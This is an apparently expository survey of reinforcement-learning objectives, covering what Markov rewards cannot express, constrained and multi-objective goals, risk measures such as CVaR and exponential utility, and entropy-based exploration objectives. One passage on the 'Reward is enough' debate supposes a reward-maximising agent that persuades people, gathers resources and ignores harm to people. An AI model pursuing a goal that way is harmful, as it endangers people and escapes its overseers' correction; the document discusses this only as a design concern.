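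| Plan | Expected hours saved | Expected fuel left over (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| A: toss a coin between one fast trip and none | 0.5 | 1 |
| B: two fast trips | 2 | −2 |
| C: two slow trips | 0 | 2 |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Even chance of B or C | 1 | 0 |

A is better than B because B exceeds the fuel allowance. Independence requires A to remain the better choice when each plan is mixed equally with C. But both mixtures stay within the allowance, because the fuel C leaves over covers what B overspends. The mixture containing B saves four times as many hours as the one containing A, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues construct the same reversal with two successive choices between two actions.

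With only one trip to make, the best policy is to toss a fair coin between fast and slow. A Markov reward makes the coin toss optimal only if both speeds earn the same reward, and then always driving fast is optimal too. Replacing the fuel limit with a penalty per litre has the same problem. If the penalty is smaller than the value of saving half an hour, the driver should always go fast. If it is larger, the driver should always go slowly, and if the two are equal, all policies are equally good.

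Constrained goals also violate the weaker condition that Bowling and colleagues find hard to deny, because the best way to continue can change once a possibility becomes certain. Suppose there is an even chance each morning that roadworks will force both trips to be slow. Before the driver knows whether there are roadworks, the best plan is to make two fast trips if the roads are clear, because the fuel balance then averages zero. If the driver learns that the roads are clear and applies the limit again, only one fast trip is allowed.

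Whether this makes the goal irrational depends on what the limit is for. If the company buys fuel by the year, the average over all days is what matters, so the driver has good reason to stick to the original plan.

### Several objectives, and the ability to go back

Skalse and Abate generalise from this case to any goal that ranks policies by several expected returns. They prove that if a single Markov reward gives the same ranking, so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. Their theorem resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

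The theorem can be explained by the fact that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. If the single reward were not equivalent to a weighted sum of the original rewards, some change in the occupancy measure would alter its expected return while leaving all the original expected returns the same. Two policies would then be equal under the goal but not under the single reward.

A Markov reward cannot express most of the ways people combine objectives without weights. Suppose a charity sends one parcel a day to one of two villages and wants to maximize the smaller of their two expected totals. If it always chooses the same village, the smaller total is zero. Tossing a coin every day gives each village half the parcels on average. Under any Markov reward, however, the expected return of the coin toss is midway between those of the two fixed policies, so it cannot be higher than both.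 Skalse and Abate prove similar results for strict priorities, counting how many targets a policy meets, and constraints. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a limit that every policy satisfies.

They also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this task by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward works in all environments. For example, a robot should stay out of a cellar whose door locks behind it, but may enter if the door opens from both sides.

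Skalse and Abate argue that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write a new reward for each building, whereas the point of reinforcement learning is to cope with unknown environments. Their argument is strongest when a robot trains in a simulator and then works in the real world, where a door may behave differently.

### What a larger state repairs

Adding information to the state lets a reward function express the cook's goal, as it did for getting dressed. If the state at dinner includes what was served at lunch, a reward of 1 for serving a different dish makes varied menus optimal and repetitive ones worse. For the robot on the grid, adding its previous move to the state is enough.

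Adding memory to the state does not let a reward function express a goal that depends on what a policy would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that unreached state generate identical histories, so they earn identical rewards no matter how much of the history is recorded.

Letting the reward depend on history doesn't help with the average fuel limit either. A running total of fuel would be enough to enforce a limit on each day separately. An average limit also depends on days that might have happened but didn't, and a record of today doesn't include those. A reward that depends on the entire history is still averaged over histories, and such averages always satisfy independence. The charity has the same difficulty, because its goal concerns expected totals. It could use a running total if it wanted the villages to receive equal numbers of parcels in every run.

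For a modal task, the state would have to include whether the agent can get back from where it is. This depends on the environment, so someone has to work it out again for each new one.

Where extra memory does help, the number of states grows with how much the agent must remember. Remembering one previous move in a grid multiplies the number of states by about four, and remembering twenty multiplies it by about a trillion. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to study Markov rewards, and Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on its whole history.

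The designer could instead hide the memory of lunch from the cook and still reward variety. This ranks the four menus correctly, but the reward at dinner then depends partly on something the cook cannot see. If an algorithm learns a value for each action in each state, the value of salad at dinner will change whenever the lunch policy does.

### More expressive formalisms

Researchers have proposed many other formalisms for specifying goals. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, compares seventeen of them. One formalism contains another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The comparison covers policies that depend only on the current state. The table lists five of the formalisms, with an example of what each cannot express.

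| Formalism | How it scores a policy | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected return, with rewards that may depend on a finite memory | A sudden jump in score after a tiny change in the policy |
| Limit average | Long-run average reward per step | A preference about the opening steps only |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the run satisfies a logical formula | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies when nothing is random |
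| Function of whole runs | Average of an arbitrary score for each complete run | "At least a 50% chance of this run, and anything above that is equally good" |
| Function of the occupancy measure | Any number computed from the occupancy measure | A preference about states that the policy never reaches |

The goal "leave the room eventually" shows how a score can jump suddenly. A policy that leaves with a probability of one in a million at each step will eventually succeed, so it scores 1 under temporal logic, while a policy that never leaves scores 0. The two policies have almost the same discounted return.

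Reward machines can express every objective that Markov rewards can. Functions of whole runs can express everything that reward machines, limit averages and temporal logic can, and functions of the occupancy measure can express all of these. They also cover two formalisms that functions of whole runs cannot fully express. One applies a function to the expected return, for example to check whether it reaches a threshold. The other is regularised reinforcement learning, which subtracts a function of the policy's action probabilities at each step. An entropy bonus is an example of regularisation, and a KL penalty has the same form except that the reference policy can differ from state to state.

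Reward machines, limit averages, temporal logic, thresholds on expected return and regularisation can each express something the other four cannot. None is therefore a safe default, and choosing among them requires some idea of the goal.

Subramani and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that none of the broadest formalisms can be optimised tractably in general. Some of the equivalences they find also depend on unrealistic resources. For instance, an objective built from several expected returns can express any function of the occupancy measure, but only with a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. A modest environment with 20 states and 5 actions would need 2,000 reward functions.

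However, a designer needs to optimise only one objective, not every objective a formalism can express. Skalse and Abate note that if that objective is a smooth function of a few expected returns, the designer can compute its gradient and improve the policy in small steps, much as in ordinary training.

The ordering also changes if policies can use memory. Two such policies can have the same occupancy measure but receive different rewards from a reward machine, so functions of the occupancy measure can no longer express every goal that reward machines can. All the proofs that one formalism cannot express every goal that another can still hold.

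Subramani and colleagues question the value of being able to express goals that a function of whole runs cannot. When only finitely many runs are possible, any ranking of distributions over runs that such a function cannot produce violates independence or continuity. Someone who accepts those axioms has little reason to want a more expressive objective, unless they think the fuel limit is a reasonable goal and so have grounds to reconsider the axioms.

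### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend a single reward on different grounds. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that tries to minimise hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the reward hypothesis, because theirs requires only that pursuing one of many possible rewards would produce these abilities. A proof that no reward function can express some goals therefore does not refute their hypothesis.

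Silver and colleagues claim that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They also claim that problems with several objectives are special cases, which a solution to the general problem would cover. The claim about risk is compatible with proofs that Markov rewards cannot represent standard forms of risk aversion, because Silver and colleagues allow both environments and rewards to depend on the whole history.

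Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is just the special case of a list of rewards with one entry. They also point out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Neither of the first two beats the third on both objectives, yet no weighting makes the third the best. If the weights sum to 1, the third policy always scores 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more.

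This argument is weaker if policies can be random. Choosing between the two extremes by coin toss gives 5 and 5 on average, both higher than the compromise's 4 and 4. The compromise is preferable only if the outcome of each run matters, and a reward that depends on the whole run can express that preference.

A stronger argument for keeping rewards separate is that priorities change. If fuel becomes more expensive, a self-driving car trained on one combined reward has to learn again with new weights. A car that received separate rewards for time, comfort, safety and fuel could have learned good policies for many weightings in advance, and could switch between them immediately. This advantage remains even when a weighted sum expresses the current goal perfectly.

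Silver and colleagues could answer that an agent might develop its own separate internal signals, as animals evolved hunger and thirst. Vamplew and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that designers who already know the relevant objectives would do better to supply them directly.

The two papers also disagree about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward for each round pebble it collects, and eventually learns to use tools, persuade people and build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that separate objectives would let people inspect the trade-offs and correct them. That is an advantage for oversight, but a list of rewards doesn't determine a policy without a rule for combining them. And if nobody includes harm to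 people among the objectives, the agent will ignore it, as the pebble collector does.

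## Objectives that weigh the spread of returns

Under the standard objective, a policy that always earns 1 scores the same as one that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The designer of a surgical robot would care about the difference. Economists and control theorists have proposed several objectives that take the spread of returns into account, and some are far harder to optimise than others.

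### Scoring a gamble

An agent that maximises expected return prefers an even chance of 0 or 2 to a sure return of 0.9, because the gamble has a mean of 1. Three common alternative objectives can reverse that preference.

Exponential utility is (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], where X is the return. A negative λ makes the agent cautious, a positive λ makes it seek risk, and as λ approaches zero the value approaches the mean return. With λ = −1, a gamble that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability is worth −log(½ + ½e⁻²), or about 0.57, so the agent prefers a certain return of 0.9.

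Variance-penalised return is the mean minus a constant times the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The gamble has a variance of 1, so with a constant of ½ it scores 0.5. For normally distributed (Gaussian) returns, exponential utility equals the mean plus λ × variance / 2, so the two objectives are identical when the constant is −λ/2. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) omits the factor of ½ from this formula.

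Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, measured by probability. For the gamble, it is 0 when α is ½. At α = 1 it is the mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst possible return. Banking regulators use it widely.

Unlike exponential utility and CVaR, the variance penalty lowers an option's score for returns above the mean as well as below it. With a penalty constant of ½, a free ticket that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, while having no ticket scores 0. Exponential utility and CVaR never rank an option below another that pays less in every case.

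### What backward recursion can optimise

Dynamic programming is the usual way to find an optimal policy when the environment is known. It starts at the last step, where it picks the best action in each state and records that action's value, and then works backwards. One step earlier, it values each action as the immediate reward plus the average recorded value of the states that may follow, and again keeps the best. It solves each state once per step, however many histories lead there.

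A fuller version of this procedure records the whole distribution of the remaining return in each state and picks the action whose distribution scores best. Marthe and colleagues studied it in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They proved that, among scores that vary continuously with the distribution, the only ones it optimises exactly in every such problem are the mean, the exponential utilities, and any score that ranks distributions in the same way as one of these. Recording less than the whole distribution cannot add to this list.

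The proof derives two properties that a score must have, each from a small decision problem:

- Independence. Chance leads either to a state where the agent chooses between distributions A and B, or to a state with a fixed distribution C. The recursion chooses between A and B without considering C. To be optimal, it needs a score whose ranking of A and B never reverses when both are mixed with C.
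- Translation. The agent earns a fixed reward c and then chooses between A and B. The recursion ignores c, because c came earlier. Adding c to every outcome must therefore never reverse the ranking either.

Independence and continuity bring in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so the score must rank distributions by the average of some utility function f. Translation then determines the shape of f. Let φ(h) be the sure return that is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or h. This tie must survive when we add any amount x to every outcome:

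f(x + φ(h)) = ½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h)

Differentiate both sides with respect to h and set h to zero. Wherever f is not flat, this gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating a second time then gives

¼ f″(x) = φ″(0) f′(x).

Since φ″(0) is a constant, f″ is the same multiple of f′ everywhere. If that multiple is zero, f is a straight line and the score is the mean; otherwise, f is an exponential.

The square root of the return, by contrast, is a utility function that satisfies independence but not translation. An agent with nothing values an even chance of 0 or 2 at a sure 0.5, so it prefers a sure 0.9. If it has already earned 10, the gamble gives a total of 10 or 12, which it values at a sure 10.98, so it prefers the gamble to the safe total of 10.9. The right action therefore depends on past earnings, which the recursion ignores. Under exponential utility with λ = −1, the gamble is worth 0.57 in the first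 case and 10.57 in the second, so the agent chooses the safe option both times. Its choice doesn't change because past earnings multiply exp(λX) by the same factor for every option.

Exponential utility is also closer to the standard objective than it looks. With λ = −1, maximising it is the same as maximising the average of 1 − e^(−G), where G is the return. If the first reward is r and the rest of the run returns G, then

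1 − e^(−(r+G)) = (1 − e^(−r)) + e^(−r) × (1 − e^(−G)).

This is a reward of 1 − e^(−r) plus a discount of e^(−r) times the utility of what follows, the form that the five axioms for a Markov reward require. If rewards are never negative, the discount stays between 0 and 1. A designer can therefore express this kind of caution with an ordinary reward function, provided the discount can vary from step to step.

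A constant discount factor makes the policy depend on the time step, which it doesn't do when the objective is the mean return. If each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, the return from step h onwards counts for only 0.9^h as much, so the recursion has to use the coefficient λ × 0.9^h at that step. The resulting policy becomes less cautious over time.

The theorem's continuity condition also excludes some scores that an agent can maximise by backward recursion. One is the worst possible return, which drops abruptly when a disaster goes from impossible to extremely unlikely.

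### When the plan changes halfway

CVaR satisfies translation, since adding 10 to every outcome adds 10 to the average of the worst half. It fails independence. Suppose an agent maximises CVaR with α = ½. A coin toss pays 2 on heads, and on tails the agent chooses between a sure 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 2.

| Choice after tails | Possible returns before the toss | CVaR before the toss | CVaR after tails |
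|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.9 | 0.9 or 2, equally likely | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gamble | 0 (one in four) or 2 (three in four) | 1.0 | 0 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to gamble if the coin lands tails, but once it has landed tails, the agent prefers the sure 0.9. Backward recursion starts from the later decision, so it chooses the plan that scores 0.9 instead of 1.0. Such an objective is called time-inconsistent, because the best plan stops being best partway through. The reversal has the same form as the Allais choices, and a resolute agent avoids it by keeping to its original plan.

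Another way to avoid it is to change the objective by applying CVaR separately at each stage. The gamble after tails then has a value of 0, so the toss yields 2 or 0, and the average of its worst half is 0. This nested measure is consistent by construction, but it can assign different values to the same distribution of returns, depending on whether the agent learns the outcome in one stage or two. If a single draw determined the return, with a one-in-four chance of 0 and a three-in-four chance of 2, the value would be 1.0 instead of 0.

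Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Kupper and Schachermayer proved that a time-consistent risk measure that depends only on the final distribution must, under mild conditions, be essentially of the exponential type. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that two periods are enough for this result, and argue that the timing of information should count as part of a financial risk. That is plausible for an investor, who may be able to act on early news, but less so in the single-gamble case, where there is nothing to decide between the two stages.

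### Carrying past reward in the state

For an agent with a square-root utility, the only history the state must include is the total earned so far. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility from that step.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* shows that, with the total in the state, a fixed number of steps and no discounting, recursion over return distributions can optimise every expected utility. Under these conditions, it can optimise an objective exactly when the objective satisfies the weaker form of independence that Colaço Carr and colleagues used, under which mixing two return distributions with a third never reverses their ranking. For example, a score that is 1 if the return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise, meets only this weaker condition. It isn't an expected utility, so no reward function reproduces it, but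 the recursion can still optimise it.

Discounting narrows the range of objectives, because multiplying all totals by the discount factor must not reverse any ranking. This rules out exponential utility but allows, for example, minimising the distance from a target. For tasks that never end, the guarantees also require that a small change in the distribution never affects the score disproportionately. Only expected utilities satisfy all these conditions, although it is still an open question whether the condition on small changes is necessary.

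The starting total can also specify how much reward the agent should collect. Suppose an agent earns 1 per apple and is trained to end with a total as close to zero as possible. If it starts at −3 it collects three apples, and if it starts at −2 it collects two. A single agent trained this way on the video game Pong could reach a range of requested scores.

CVaR is not an expected utility, so recording past reward is not enough by itself. But it can be rewritten as the maximum, over all thresholds b, of

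b − (1/α) × E[shortfall of the return below b].

For any fixed b, this is an expected utility, which the recursion can handle. In the coin problem the best threshold is 2. The sure 0.9 falls short of it by 0.55 on average and scores 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, while the gamble falls short by 0.5 on average and scores 1.0. The recursion now finds the better plan, but this requires a search over thresholds and a state that includes a continuous, unbounded total.

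A method from 2015 seemed to remove the need to record past reward by tracking a current risk level between 0 and 1 instead. CVaR is the expected return after an imaginary opponent shifts probability towards bad outcomes, multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. Each step's shift counts towards this limit, and the risk level records how much of it remains. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives counterexamples in which the method selects the wrong policy. In one, it computes a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0.

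Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to the risk level. The algorithm computes this level from the opponent's predicted shifts, and the agent does not observe it. When the algorithm calculates a policy's value, it lets the agent's actions change with the opponent's shifts. A real policy must commit to its actions first, so the calculated value can be too high. Godbout and Durand also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

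### Does a larger state rescue the variance penalty?

Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its objective is the mean total reward minus four times the variance.

| Policy | Total | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the opposite of the first reward | Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
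| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2, equally likely | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Toss between these two, with weights ¼ and ¾ | 1 (five in eight) or 2 (three in eight) | 1.375 | 0.234 | 0.44 |

The best policy depends on the first reward, so an agent that has forgotten that reward cannot follow the policy. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the example violates temporal γ-indifference and that enlarging the state solves the problem. They are right about the optimal policy, because once the state records the first reward, a reward of 1 for choosing its opposite makes the best policy optimal.

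But that reward does not express the goal. The third policy is a mixture of the other two and scores lower than both, which is impossible for an expected return. Variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return, and squaring an average is not linear. The goal therefore violates independence as well, and adding memory cannot fix this.

The reward also fails when the environment changes. Suppose the first reward is 1 with probability 0.9. Always choosing 1 then has a mean of 1.9 and a variance of 0.09, so it scores 1.54, while choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1. After a first reward of 1, the agent should therefore choose 0 in the original environment and 1 in the new one. Its history is the same in both cases, and only the probability that the first reward would have been 0 differs.

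Extra memory does reduce the problem to a search over one number, b. The variance of X is the minimum of E[(X − b)²] over b, and the minimum occurs when b is the mean. For a fixed b, the objective becomes an expected utility, which recursion can optimise if the state includes past reward. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, alternate between finding the best policy for the current b and resetting b to that policy's mean. In the example, starting at b = 1 leads to choosing the opposite, which has a mean of 1, so the search stops at the best policy. Starting at b = 1.5 leads to always choosing 1, which has a mean of 1.5, so the search stops at a policy with half the score.

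Xia and Yu prove that their algorithm reaches a local optimum in general, and a global one under a condition that a standard portfolio problem satisfies. It found only local optima in their experiments on inventory management. The general problem is NP-hard, according to *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011), so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Whole-number rewards make the problem easier because the running total can take only a few values. For example, rewards between −10 and 10 over 100 steps allow at most 2,001 totals.

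The variance penalty is also time-inconsistent. Once the first reward is known, nothing random remains, so an agent that replans always chooses 1. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, compare two standard responses for an investor. The investor can commit to the best initial plan, or make the best decision at each step given how they will decide later. By their formulas, in an example with one risky asset, commitment improves the objective by 0.48 over ten periods compared with holding only the riskless bond, and the second approach by 0.40. Over fifty periods, the improvements are 6.1 and 2.0.

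They also find that a larger state, the whole probability distribution of the investor's wealth, restores consistency. In the two-reward example, the state after the first step would be "0 or 1 with equal chance", and the action would be a complete rule such as "choose the opposite". This works because the state includes the outcomes that did not occur as well as the one that did. Xia and Yu consider this state too large to compute with.

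### A reason to hold a goal, or to use it

Marthe and colleagues' theorem rests on two properties, independence and translation. Money-pump arguments separately support independence, but translation has no comparable defence. An investor with a square-root utility violates translation by taking more risks as they grow richer, yet they still maximise expected utility and nobody can exploit them for it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that caution ought to take the exponential form.

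Exponential utility also has implications that few people would accept. With λ = −1, an even chance of 0 or a prize is worth at most log 2, about 0.693, however large the prize, so the agent prefers a sure 0.7 to an even chance of a million. With λ = −0.001, the limit is still only about 693. Ease of computation is not a good reason to use exponential utility for someone who doesn't already have these preferences.

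Training on exponential utility can make sense even when the real goal is a different risk measure. If returns are roughly normal, or vary little compared with 1/|λ|, the result will be close to what a variance penalty would give. The designer can then check the trained policy against the real goal, for example by estimating its CVaR from the average of the worst returns over many runs. Risk-sensitive training can also help designers who don't care about risk. Marthe and colleagues cite experiments in which it produced higher expected returns or faster learning, possibly because it changed how the agents explored.

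Being hard to compute does not discredit a goal either, but the variance penalty has a more serious problem. In the two-reward example, it favours a policy that never earns more than always choosing 1 and earns less half the time. That preference suits a power grid operator who wants steady output, but not someone who wants more reward and fears bad runs. CVaR suits the latter better if they can fix the policy in advance, even though it is time-inconsistent.

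For some goals, a wide spread of returns is an advantage. For example, a researcher who uses an agent to search for faster algorithms can keep the best result and discard every failure. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* also considers an optimistic version of CVaR, which averages only the best outcomes, and compares it with the optimism in AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searched for ways to multiply matrices. Expected return doesn't suit this researcher's goal because it includes the failures, which do almost no harm.

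## Objectives defined on how often states are visited

A designer who sends a robot to survey an unfamiliar building may want it to spend time in every room without having a reward in mind. This goal concerns the robot's occupancy measure, which describes how often it visits each state. Expected return is a linear function of that measure, but an objective can also be a nonlinear function, such as the measure's entropy or its distance from a target.

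Researchers call this field general-utility reinforcement learning. They call it convex or concave-utility reinforcement learning when a mixture of two occupancy measures never scores worse than the average of their scores.

### Coverage, imitation and goals

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proposes maximising the entropy of the distribution of states that a policy visits, so that an agent can learn to explore before anyone gives it a task. This entropy is highest when the agent visits all states equally often. The paper also considers minimising the KL divergence between this distribution and a chosen target. The forward KL is stricter because it is infinite if the policy never visits some state that the target includes.

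In imitation learning, the target is the occupancy measure of an expert. One early method minimises the squared distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. A later method, GAIL, trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier classifies as the expert's. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that GAIL minimises the average of the KL divergences from the two occupancy measures to their midpoint. DIAYN, a method for discovering varied skills, maximises a quantity of the same form, which pushes the skills towards different states.

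The target distribution can also represent a goal. Goal-reaching tasks usually give a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the agent learns nothing until it first gets there. *f-Policy Gradients* (Agarwal, Stone and colleagues, 2023) instead minimises a divergence between the distribution of states the agent visits and a distribution concentrated at the goal. If the goal is a single state, the forward KL is −log of how often the agent visits that state, so it ranks policies exactly as the usual reward does.

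The reverse KL is infinite for a single goal state, because the agent has to pass through other states on the way. It becomes usable if the goal distribution g gives every state some probability. Minimising it is then the same as maximising

(average of log g(s) over the states visited) + (entropy of the states visited).

When the target distribution is a bell curve around the goal, the first term penalises the squared distance from the goal, and the second rewards exploration. In three simulated mazes, this version, reverse KL, had the highest success rates, and chi-squared came second. (Agarwal and colleagues use the opposite convention and call this version forward KL.) Neither divergence has forward KL's guarantee that its optimum also maximises visits to the goal. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that objectives that keep visits spread out do better in large mazes. The evidence is modest,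 with only three training runs per method, and it concerns which objective trains well, not which one states the goal correctly.

Spreading out visits is different from making actions more random, because an agent that steps in random directions tends to stay near its starting point. In a grid where a wall shielded the goal, GAIL had trouble getting around it even with a bonus for random actions. The bonus for random actions is also not linear in the occupancy measure (*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, 2026).

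### Why no fixed reward gives an even split

Suppose the building is a hallway with one room on each side. The robot enters a room and the door locks behind it, so a policy is the probability p of going left. Counting only time spent in the rooms, the left room has an occupancy of p and the right room 1 − p. The entropy of these occupancies is highest at p = ½, where it is 0.693 nats, and zero if the robot always picks the same room.

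No reward that depends only on the room has p = ½ as its unique optimum. If the reward per step is L in the left room and R in the right room, the expected return is proportional to pL + (1 − p)R. At p = ½ this is the midpoint of L and R, which can be the maximum only if L and R are equal. In that case every policy is optimal, including always going left.

The same argument works in any environment, because an average of returns reaches the maximum only if every part of the mixture does. Zahavy and colleagues make the same point by noting that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas sometimes only a random policy maximises entropy.

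This problem does not arise in every environment. If the doors stay open and the robot can switch rooms at every step, a reward of 1 for each switch makes it alternate between rooms, so its long-run visits are even. This reward still ranks some other policies incorrectly. For example, choosing a room by coin toss at every step also produces even long-run visits but earns half as much.

### A reward that keeps changing

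Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can still optimise these objectives if the reward changes during training. The method of Zahavy and colleagues uses the fact that a concave function lies on or below all its tangents, so its value at any point is the lowest value that any tangent gives there. Each tangent is linear in the occupancy measure, so it is equivalent to a reward function plus a constant. For entropy, the tangent at a distribution q gives each state s a reward of −log q(s), which is large for states rarely visited under q.

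Maximising the objective then becomes a game between two algorithms. The first picks a policy to maximise the current reward, and the second picks a tangent to minimise that policy's score. The second algorithm can simply use the tangent at the average of all visits so far.

Suppose the robot's initial policy goes left with probability 0.9. The reward is then −log 0.9 = 0.11 in the left room and −log 0.1 = 2.30 in the right room, so the second policy always goes right. The average of the two policies goes left 45% of the time. The reward is now 0.80 in the left room and 0.60 in the right room, so the third policy always goes left. After each of the first six rounds, the average probability of going left is 0.90, 0.45, 0.63, 0.48, 0.58 and 0.48, and it continues to approach ½.

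After the first round, each policy goes to one room every time, and only the average of the policies solves the problem. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues is a special case of this game. It turns the average into a usable policy by picking one of the policies at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. Under standard conditions on the two algorithms, the average's shortfall from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

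*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, whose title echoes *Reward is enough*, shows that maximising rewards is enough as a method of optimisation, since any algorithm that can do so can also solve these problems. But the result counts against reward as a way to state goals, because the designer has to state the goal as a function of the occupancy measure, and nobody could compute the changing rewards without that function. The reward for entering the left room, for example, rises from 0.11 to 0.80 although nothing about the room has changed.

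Letting rewards depend on the whole history, as Silver and colleagues do, doesn't help, because the rewards here depend on what other policies did in other runs. A robot trained only on the reward from the last round would go to the same room every time.

The changing rewards also require an estimate of how often the current mixture visits each state, which is difficult when there are too many states to count. Zahavy and colleagues note that if each round needs fresh data, the number of runs grows with the inverse cube of the error, so halving the error takes eight times as many runs. They conjecture that reusing old data would reduce this to four times, as in standard reinforcement learning. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the gradient of the objective as a temporary reward, estimates the current visits by regression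 on old data, and bounds the resulting errors.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the objective depend on another parameter as well as the occupancy measure. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations* aims to produce policies for new objectives without retraining for each one.

### Even on average, but not in any single run

A robot that tosses a coin in the hallway maximises the entropy of its average visits, but it spends the whole of each run in one room. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that the usual theory evaluates a policy by its visits averaged over infinitely many runs, whereas users run it a limited number of times. One can instead compute the entropy of the visits in each run and then average the results, which gives zero for every policy in the building with locking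 doors.

The two measures can also favour different policies. Suppose the doors stay open and the robot has time for exactly two room visits, returning to the hallway in between. This example is simplified from *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022).

| Doors | Policy | Average share of visits to left room | Entropy of average visits | Average entropy per run |
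|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Always go left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock | Toss a coin | ½ | 0.693 | 0 |
| Stay open | Toss a coin before each visit | ½ | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Stay open | Go left, then to the unvisited room | ½ | 0.693 | 0.693 |

With open doors, the coin-tossing robot visits the same room twice in half of its runs, and it can't do better if it knows only that it is in the hallway. A robot that remembers which room it has visited covers both rooms every time without tossing a coin. Mutti and colleagues prove that, in general, some policy that never randomises is optimal for the single-run objective if it has full memory, because once the state includes the history, the entropy of a run is an ordinary reward given at the end.

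Memory has no such benefit for the average-visits objective, because any policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same average visits. In each state, the counterpart takes each action as often as the original policy does on average.

The gap depends on the number of runs. If ten robots each toss a coin in a building with locking doors and the designer pools their visits, the entropy averages 0.64, close to 0.693. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) prove in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that for strongly curved objectives, the gap can't shrink faster than one over the number of runs.

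Making each run longer is a less reliable way to close the gap. One infinitely long run gives the same result as infinitely many runs if the objective uses the long-run average of visits and the agent always ends up circulating among the same set of states. Doors that lock break the second condition. Discounting also preserves the gap, because the early steps keep most of the weight however long the run lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten steps account for 65% of the total weight.

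### The cost of optimising single runs

The single-run objective is much harder to optimise. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) show this in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* using subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. An agent goes through the numbers one at a time, taking or leaving each. Its objective is the squared difference between its total and the target, which can reach zero only if a solution exists. An algorithm that was fast for every smooth, convex single-run objective would therefore solve subset sum quickly too.

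The agent only has to remember how often it has visited each state, with discounting where it applies, and not the order of its visits. But there are still about ten million ways to divide twenty undiscounted visits among ten states. Santos and colleagues therefore use a planner that simulates possible continuations from the current visit counts at each step and picks the most promising action, rather than computing a complete policy in advance.

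This planner did better than the best memoryless policy for average visits on eight of nine small problems and tied on the other, when each run was scored on its own. When the task was to explore a simulated frozen lake evenly, the planner scored 0.40, where lower is better. The policy optimised for average visits, the wrong measure for a single run, scored 0.48, only slightly better than random actions at 0.51. The planner needs a simulator of the environment and used 4,000 search iterations per step, so these results don't show that the approach would work at scale.

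### Which objective a user is likely to mean

Mutti and colleagues give the example of an investor who deploys a trading strategy once and cares about the result of that run, not the average over hypothetical runs. The same is true of someone surveying a single building. These users almost certainly want the single-run objective, and training on average visits is at best an approximation of it.

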